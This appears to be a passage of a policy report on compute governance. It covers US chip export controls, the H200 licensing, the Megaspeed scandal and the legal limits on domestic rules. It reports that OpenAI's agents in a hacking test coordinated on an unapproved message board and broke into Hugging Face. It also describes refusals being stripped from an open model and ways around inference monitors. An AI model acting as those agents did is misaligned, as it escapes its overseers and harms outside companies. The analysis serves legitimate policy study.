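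| Agents misbehaving at their own developer | Many, already in the developer's hands | Stop them once somebody notices | Outside evaluators, incident reports |
| Companion chatbot | A few servers | Very little | Age checks, design rules, safety staff |
| Released model run by a criminal | One server | Nothing after release | Software fixes, police work |
| Small model making fake images | One gaming card | Nothing | Platforms, app stores, criminal law |

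Control of chips works best against a new frontier training run, as the 100,000-chip cluster showed. It works less well against training the models that people later release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly half of the EU's threshold or less. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index about half a year after GPT-5 came out, with roughly a tenth of the compute, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. At the rate used earlier, training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 2,000 H100s for 100 days, so a regulator who waited for a run the size of OpenAI's would miss it.

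A chatbot service for hundreds of millions of people depends on large numbers of chips, and a government could order the data centers to cut it off. Its users would notice within minutes, the same difficulty that left the TikTok ban unenforced. Rationing chips would make the answers slower or shorter, but not more accurate or less flattering. If the government wants the company to change how the chatbot talks to children, it has to tell the company so. A correction to a closed model reaches every user at once, but that was also true of Facebook's feed.

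The clearest recent case of agents misbehaving at their own developer occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

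The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could stop them because it controlled the machines, but for a week it did not know that it needed to. A regulator would have learned only that OpenAI had a lot of chips from a register of large clusters. A compute provider might have done better if it had known that the test was meant to be isolated, because traffic to an outside company would then have looked suspicious. If the agents had copied themselves to rented servers elsewhere, control of OpenAI's chips would not have been enough to stop them.

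Criminals with a released model need far less hardware. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports tests by the American developer Anthropic on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. On a benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's closed model from April. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an attack from publicly known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Anthropic's researchers could also weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of its abilities.

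Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. Epoch AI has no such product, and its result supports the same conclusion. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

No compute provider would flag a customer who spends $20 or $1,000. The duties Heim and colleagues proposed start at workloads costing tens of millions of dollars, and the November 2026 rule starts at the equivalent of 750 H100s. Other oversight has a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly has so far not covered open ones.

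Defenders can use the same models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, thinks that claim is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. They disagree about how quickly defenders can act, which controlling chips does not change.

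Controlling chips fails to limit fake images, even at the training stage. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, runs on an ordinary gaming card. Its published model card lists about 150,000 chip-hours of training on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, which is less than a month. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that language models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. According to the fuller text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, a suitable card costs under $2,500, and the real lag may be longer because developers tend to tune small models to the tests. Limiting fake images requires acting on the people who make them or the places where they spread. The app stores and payment firms that dropped other services could drop an app that undresses people in photographs.

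Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, are the closest AI equivalent to social media in the harms they might cause. By a rough calculation, they need little hardware. Suppose an app has 100,000 daily users who each receive 100 replies of 100 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). That makes a billion tokens a day, or about 11,600 a second. If an eight-chip server produces 10,000 tokens a second, which is plausible for a mid-sized model answering many people at once, two servers cover the average load and perhaps five cover the evening peak. The provider renting out those servers would see a small business customer, and would have no right to read the months of conversation in which any harm would occur.

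### Control at the inference stage

Since most of these harms happen while a model is running, some researchers want to govern inference directly. Ansari lists twenty mechanisms that monitor a model's activity, verify claims about it, or enforce limits on it. One is monitoring the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. For fifteen of the twenty, Ansari found that a major company already uses the underlying technology commercially, but this doesn't mean the technology would hold up as a legal safeguard. A second rater independently scored the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five.

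Ansari also considers who might want to defeat each mechanism. Users can spread a forbidden request over many accounts, the company running the model can lie about which model it is running, and people who retrain an open model can remove its refusals. The fifteen mechanisms work when the company is honest and the user has low or medium skill, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Retraining removes limits built into a model but not limits outside it, such as a cloud company's power to close an account.

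Compute providers could do part of this work. Heim and colleagues think that, with more research, providers might offer confidential computing, which would let customers prove facts about their work without revealing it. A company could then show an inspector that the chatbot it is running is the version that passed its safety tests. This would be useful for the mass service and perhaps for agents. Providers also have some experience of acting on content, because laws already require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

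Know-your-customer checks are harder to apply to inference than to training. A company that trains a frontier model is one large customer with a contract lasting months, while inference consists of an enormous number of small requests, many sent by other programs. Ansari notes that checking each request affects users' privacy much more than checking a training run does. A rule for inference would come closer to inspecting the content of each customer's requests than to verifying the customer's identity, as a bank does when someone opens an account.

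The approach leaves out several of the cases. Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms that rent out hardware, so services that sell ready-made models fall outside their proposal, although they say the same methods could help there. Ansari rates only inference on major commercial providers, and treats models that people run on their own machines as a gap in coverage. The criminal and the maker of fake images can both use such models. The rules for use within a developer's own company are also unsettled. The EU's AI Act covers such use with narrow exceptions, according to research that Ansari cites, but nobody has worked out in detail what the duties require while a model is running.

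### Different in degree or in kind

If controlling chips can address so few harms from use, regulators may have more to learn from social media than from arms control. Appel (2024) makes this case in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*. Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford who had worked on two research projects with Meta, compared chatbots and social platforms on 21 features and found that they matched on 12. Both record what users do, adapt to them over time, cover any subject, and make decisions that outsiders can't inspect. Both also have to choose what content to allow, which exposes them to the same accusations of bias.

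Chatbots and social media platforms differed on nine features. A chatbot converses with the user directly, while a platform connects people to each other. Platforms show users an endless stream of content, while chatbots usually respond only when prompted. Chatbot companies also moderate content before the user sees it, often invisibly, whereas platforms mostly remove posts afterward. Appel concludes that for regulation these are mostly "differences in degree, and not differences in kind," and that lawmakers can save time by borrowing what worked for social media.

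The remedies borrowed from social media don't involve hardware. Appel recommends explanations that ordinary users can understand, independent audits like those the EU requires of large platforms, and access for outside researchers. Past access programs at Meta and TikTok were helpful but imperfect, so a good program would need steady funding, lasting access to the data, freedom to publish, and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. Appel also recommends that AI companies hire more people to work on issues such as election integrity and children's wellbeing. At the time of writing, their teams for this work were much smaller than those of the large social media companies. Appel admits that self-regulation didn't always work for social media, which is why many of the laws came later.

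Appel's argument is convincing for the mass service and the companion chatbot. The harm builds up through use, and users reach the model through a company, so researchers with access to usage data could find harms that control of chips would never reveal. The case for these remedies is arguably stronger for companion chatbots than for social media, because people may become more attached to a product that talks back than to a feed.

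Appel's comparison treats moderation before the user sees anything as a normal feature of generative AI, but this holds only while the developer controls the model. Users can remove the moderation from a released model. No social platform ever gave its users a complete working copy of itself without the moderation team, so this looks like a difference in kind between social media and generative AI. The comparison also doesn't cover a system that attacks another company's computers, because Appel was looking at media and deliberately kept to content moderation. In 2024 it was still reasonable to describe generative AI as answering one prompt at a time.

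Some of the remedies work even where the comparison with social media fails. The public knows how OpenAI's agents coordinated in July partly because METR, an outside group, investigated them. That investigation resembled the researcher access that Appel recommends. More safety staff might have found the attack before its victim did. Neither remedy would help against a criminal running GLM-5.3 at home. The last company that could have prevented that harm was Z.ai, before it published the weights.

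## Whether governments will use the lever, and for what

Since gaining power over advanced AI chips in October 2022, American officials have imposed some controls, announced others that they never applied, and charged for exceptions. In November 2026, days after a scandal at Nvidia, they tightened the rules again.

### American chip rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, arguing that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own population. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. These reasons concern a rival state, and the risks of AI systems themselves played no visible part. ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November.

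The October 2023 rule closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. It also restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly address renting the chips' computing power to such an entity. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

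In November 2026 BIS took the position that the 2023 rule had covered rentals all along. WilmerHale describes a narrower version, in which the rule applied only if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS also urged companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. If BIS is right, officials did not enforce the rule for three years against what ChinaTalk estimates to be the largest source of Chinese computing power.

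The Biden administration published its most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule would have let about eighteen close partners buy chips almost freely and blocked nearly all sales to countries under an American arms embargo. Most other countries, including India, would have faced national caps. A company could have exceeded the caps if it met American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and kept most of its computing power in the United States and partner countries. The rule would also have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

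This was the closest the United States came to making chips a reward for good security, although the standards covered theft and diversion, not model safety. Companies never had to comply. Morrison Foerster recounts that industry and American allies protested, and that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS formally rescinded the rule only when its replacement took effect on 19 November 2026.

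The Trump administration's policy on the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China, changed faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the chip there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed itself and promised the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

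### The H200 and its conditions

In December 2025 Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip with about the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. The rule that put this into effect appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Until then BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications. Now it would consider them case by case, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter met several conditions:

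- American customers must not wait longer for their own orders, and the chips for China must not take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own remote users, and the exporter must list those connected to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
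- An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says.

The cap is set relative to American purchases, so China's allowance grows with them. Chinese companies sought 3.4 million chips in the first months. To approve them all, BIS would have needed proof that Nvidia and AMD had shipped at least 6.8 million to American users.

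The rule also, oddly, gives a Chinese company that wants H200s in Beijing a case-by-case review but applies a presumption of denial if it wants them in Malaysia. Chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan can't go straight to China on the easier terms, because those apply only to exports from the United States. The chips have to enter the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export-control law forbids fees for license applications, so an import tariff is probably easier to defend than the 15 percent share Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay in 2025.

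Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for China, about a quarter of those requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the approvals on 19 November 2026. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, the approved chips would have raised the computing power inside China by about half. They also exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled there in two years. Licensing decisions could therefore matter more than the smuggling officials were trying to stop.

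More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the committee noted are on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. McGuire, the former Biden official, called this "astonishing." The listing dates weaken his criticism somewhat. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, but added the other three only briefly in February 2026 and did not list them again until June. Tencent alone accounts for 17 percent of the approved chips.

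Few of the chips reached China at first. About ten companies had permission by May 2026, but none had received a delivery. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200.

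By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

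| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Still in force, with many changes |
| October 2023 | Extension to the A800 and H800, and to chips shipped abroad for Chinese companies | In force; BIS said in November 2026 that it had always covered some rentals |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | BIS declined to enforce it in May 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026 |
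| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | The administration promised licenses in July 2025 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | 879,000 chips approved by May, very few shipped by July, shipments stopped by November |
| November 2026 | License requirement for renting advanced chips to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

Congress has mostly wanted stricter controls than the president. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would direct Commerce to require licenses for certain chips. The bill had a prominent opponent in the White House (Roll Call, 2026). According to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the bill would write security requirements from the H200 rule into law and keep "weapon-enabling AI" from hostile militaries.

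### Megaspeed

The November 2026 rule came out of a dispute within the administration about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. It has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, and American officials suspect it diverted some of them to China. Epoch AI had already counted Megaspeed among the two largest alleged smuggling cases.

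The Justice and Commerce departments have publicly outlined the Megaspeed investigation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Its public statement did not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports, and no court has ruled on the matter.

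While the investigation ran, Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative all wanted BIS to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have required licenses for exports to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 13 November 2026 that they had favored this for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports that only Commerce had the power to act. On 11 November, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Bessent confronted Lutnick over the delay. Bessent declined to comment on a similar report in The New York Times.

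Claims about why Commerce waited are less certain. The New York Times reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on chip sales to China. Axios reported that he had received a classified warning in the spring about contact between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former head of Megaspeed whom American intelligence suspects of spying. China denies the spying allegation. An unnamed person familiar with the BIS investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened in it. Agencies can also hold back other measures simply because a case has gone to prosecutors, though Bessent's complaint suggests that his department did not consider that reason enough here.

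Huang resigned on 12 November, four days after Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation. The company has not said the investigation caused his departure. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* reports that the board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's confidential information. It also reports that no public evidence shows Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation.

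Within days the government had the rental rule it had lacked since 2023. BIS (2026) announced it with the unusual remark that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of how divided the departments were. Meanwhile, House Democrats asked Commerce to provide its records by 1 December. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Republican committee chairmen wanted to question Huang and Kessler, and that Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

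The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Shenzhen. Trump could have postponed the rule to protect the meeting, so the timing is some evidence of resolve. But the rule had been possible all along, and it took a scandal, a public quarrel between cabinet members and the threat of hearings to produce it. The policy was no clearer after the meeting. At a briefing on 20 November Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," and promised "tremendous penalties," although the rule BIS had just issued allows data centers abroad under license. He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials.

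### What the conditions require

The American controls determine who gets chips, mostly by nationality. None of them requires a developer, foreign or American, to show that its models are safe. The H200 rule requires an independent laboratory to test the chips, but not the models trained on them. A Chinese company that passed the screening could use its H200s to train a model that gave anyone instructions for making a pathogen, and then publish the weights, without breaking any condition the rule sets on the exporter's application.

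The same licenses could have required buyers of Nvidia chips to accept safety commitments, as Suleyman proposed in 2023. In November 2025 the administration showed that it can attach conditions when it allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, on terms that covered security and reporting. Across these decisions, officials have used access to chips to slow China's military and its AI companies, to raise money and to win concessions on trade. They have also reserved supply for American customers, which speeds up AI development at home.

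The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks American developers for voluntary commitments. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding." The government licenses Nvidia's exports, but the accord's published steps do not make a developer's chip supply depend on whether it keeps its promises.

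Outside auditors could still do much of what Appel recommended for social media, and they would learn more about a model than a chip inspector can. But if an auditor finds a serious problem, the company decides what to do about it, much as the platforms did with their own research on harm.

Texas, by contrast, has used a physical point of control inside the United States. It paused grid approvals for data centers because of concerns about electricity. The pause supports Sastry and colleagues' argument that officials can act on a large AI site before it opens. But it is a crude tool for AI safety because it wasn't designed for that purpose. It delays companies that test carefully for safety as much as careless ones, along with data centers that store bank records or videos. It also gives developers that already have a connection an advantage over competitors still waiting for one.

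### Legal limits on domestic use

American export law gives the government far more freedom to control chip sales abroad than at home. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods that leave the United States, goods that move between foreign countries, and changes of user within a foreign country. It does not cover a sale from Nvidia to a developer in California. The act also frees BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and hear objections before a rule takes effect, which is why the H200 rule could apply on the day it appeared. An agency that wanted to regulate domestic chip purchases would need another law and would normally have to follow the slower procedure.

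Existing laws offer only partial substitutes. President Biden based the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information about industries important to defense. That authority to collect information does not include the power to stop a training run. Emergency economic powers require a foreign threat, and their exceptions for personal communication and informational materials helped defeat Trump's first TikTok ban in 2020.

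A bold reading of an old law would also be vulnerable in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Who may train advanced AI is plausibly such a question. WilmerHale has raised similar doubts about the rental rule, even though that rule applies abroad, where BIS's authority is strongest.

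Congress could fill the gap, but the Constitution would limit how. The closest free-speech precedent may be *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so the tax fell on a handful of large papers. Chips are arguably a physical input to speech, as paper and ink are, and a rule that applied only above a compute threshold would also fall on a few large companies. But Minnesota was raising money from the press, whereas a safety rule would target what a system can do, and the Court accepted a much heavier burden on speech in the TikTok case. Still, an official who used chip licenses to punish a developer for its chatbot's political answers would have a very weak legal case.

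Under the reasoning of *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), US regulators could probably require compute providers to record their large customers, as Heim and colleagues propose, but would have to let a provider challenge a demand to see those records. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because a hotel that refused risked punishment without first having a chance to object before a neutral official. The Court did not question the duty to keep the register. Courts allow more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but data centers are not yet one of them.

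The government might also owe compensation if it made a company leave a cluster worth billions of dollars idle. None of these limits rules out a domestic law. California and New York already regulate developers by training compute, and neither needed control over chips. The chip bills that have advanced furthest in Congress, such as the Remote Access Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, all concern foreign buyers.

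### Allies, China and countries without a share

The United States shares control of the lever with other governments. It reaches foreign factories mainly through the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so TSMC has to comply. The rule works best when the foreign company's government agrees, because that government can also control spare parts, servicing and goods with little American content.

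The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required export licenses for some older machines. Japan, whose companies make other essential chipmaking equipment and most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print chip patterns, restricted exports of 23 types of equipment in July 2023. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025. South Korea has been more hesitant. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that depend on American permission for their equipment, so both Washington and Beijing can put pressure on Seoul.

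Any of these governments could in principle make safety a condition of supply, which Washington has not done. The Netherlands has the strongest position on paper, since TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all need new EUV machines to expand. But a Dutch minister who tried this alone would face opposition from the United States and every chipmaker, over products that other companies design and still others use. So far, these governments have used their power to join American restrictions, limit them or protect their own firms.

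China also has a chokepoint, because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In late September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met three weeks later, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. The United States gave up a significant export control, at least temporarily, because China could close a chokepoint too.

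China could take further measures. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the rental rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the broader trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing sees Trump as its best option against further controls, since divisions in his administration are driving them. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the chip rules as a test of the truce.

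A middle power that makes no essential part of a chip has less to bargain with, but it still has some leverage. Since 19 November 2026, for example, a Brazilian company has needed an American license to buy advanced chips, while an American cloud company building in Brazil has not. The easiest way for Brazilian laboratories to get computing power is therefore to rent it from Americans. Brazil can't change that rule, but it controls the land, water and electricity that the American company needs. It could trade them for a guaranteed share of the computing power or for a right to inspect how the site screens its customers. If it asked for too much, the company might build in a neighboring country instead.

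It can also regulate what reaches its own users. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever they were trained, and developers would not like to lose a market of more than 200 million people. For the harms of chatbots and fake images, regulation is probably a better tool than a chip factory would be. It offers little protection against a dangerous model trained elsewhere, where a middle power can only press the governments that control the chokepoints. Joining Pax Silica, as India has decided to do, is one way to be heard by those governments, with the drawback Schoemaker describes. Buying chips jointly with other countries, and using software that runs on several makers' chips, would make each country somewhat less dependent.

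### Whether this repeats the story of social media

On a pessimistic reading, chip regulation is repeating what happened with social media. The US government could have forced TikTok out of the app stores, but for a year the president declined to enforce the law requiring this. With chips, the government did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the H20 ban lasted three months, and BIS says it did not use a rule on rentals for three years. Nvidia lobbied for months before Trump allowed the H200, as the platforms had lobbied against rules on content and privacy. In this view, concentration works against regulators because a company important enough to be a chokepoint is also important enough to get the White House's attention.

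The opposite reading is that national security gives chip controls support that social media rules never had. BIS began approving H200s for Chinese buyers more than three years after the first controls, and approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. Biden and Trump disagreed about most other technology policy, yet neither let Nvidia sell its best chips to China or sought to let ASML sell EUV machines there. Votes in Congress favor the controls by wide margins. Licensed sales to China were only about 2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, so the company has less to lose from strict controls than it once did.

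The TikTok law complicates this second reading, because its purpose was also national security. That was enough to pass the law, but not to get it enforced once the president saw other advantages in delay. Chip policy has had the same weakness whenever a trade deal was at stake. The better explanation for the chip controls lasting longer is probably that ordinary Americans lose nothing they can see when a Chinese company fails to get a chip.

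The security motive also does little to address risks that begin at home. An official who fears falling behind China has reason to deny chips to Alibaba and to make sure that OpenAI gets all it wants. The same motive could lead officials to restrict American companies if they came to see an American model as a danger in itself. The Hugging Face attack might have prompted that change, but the government responded with a voluntary accord. Barnett thinks that leaders who feared a catastrophe would accept much stricter measures, and the record since 2022 neither contradicts nor tests his view.

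The controls on China will be tested sooner, in early 2027, when BIS will have to decide whether existing data centers may keep renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The trade truce comes up for renewal at about the same time.
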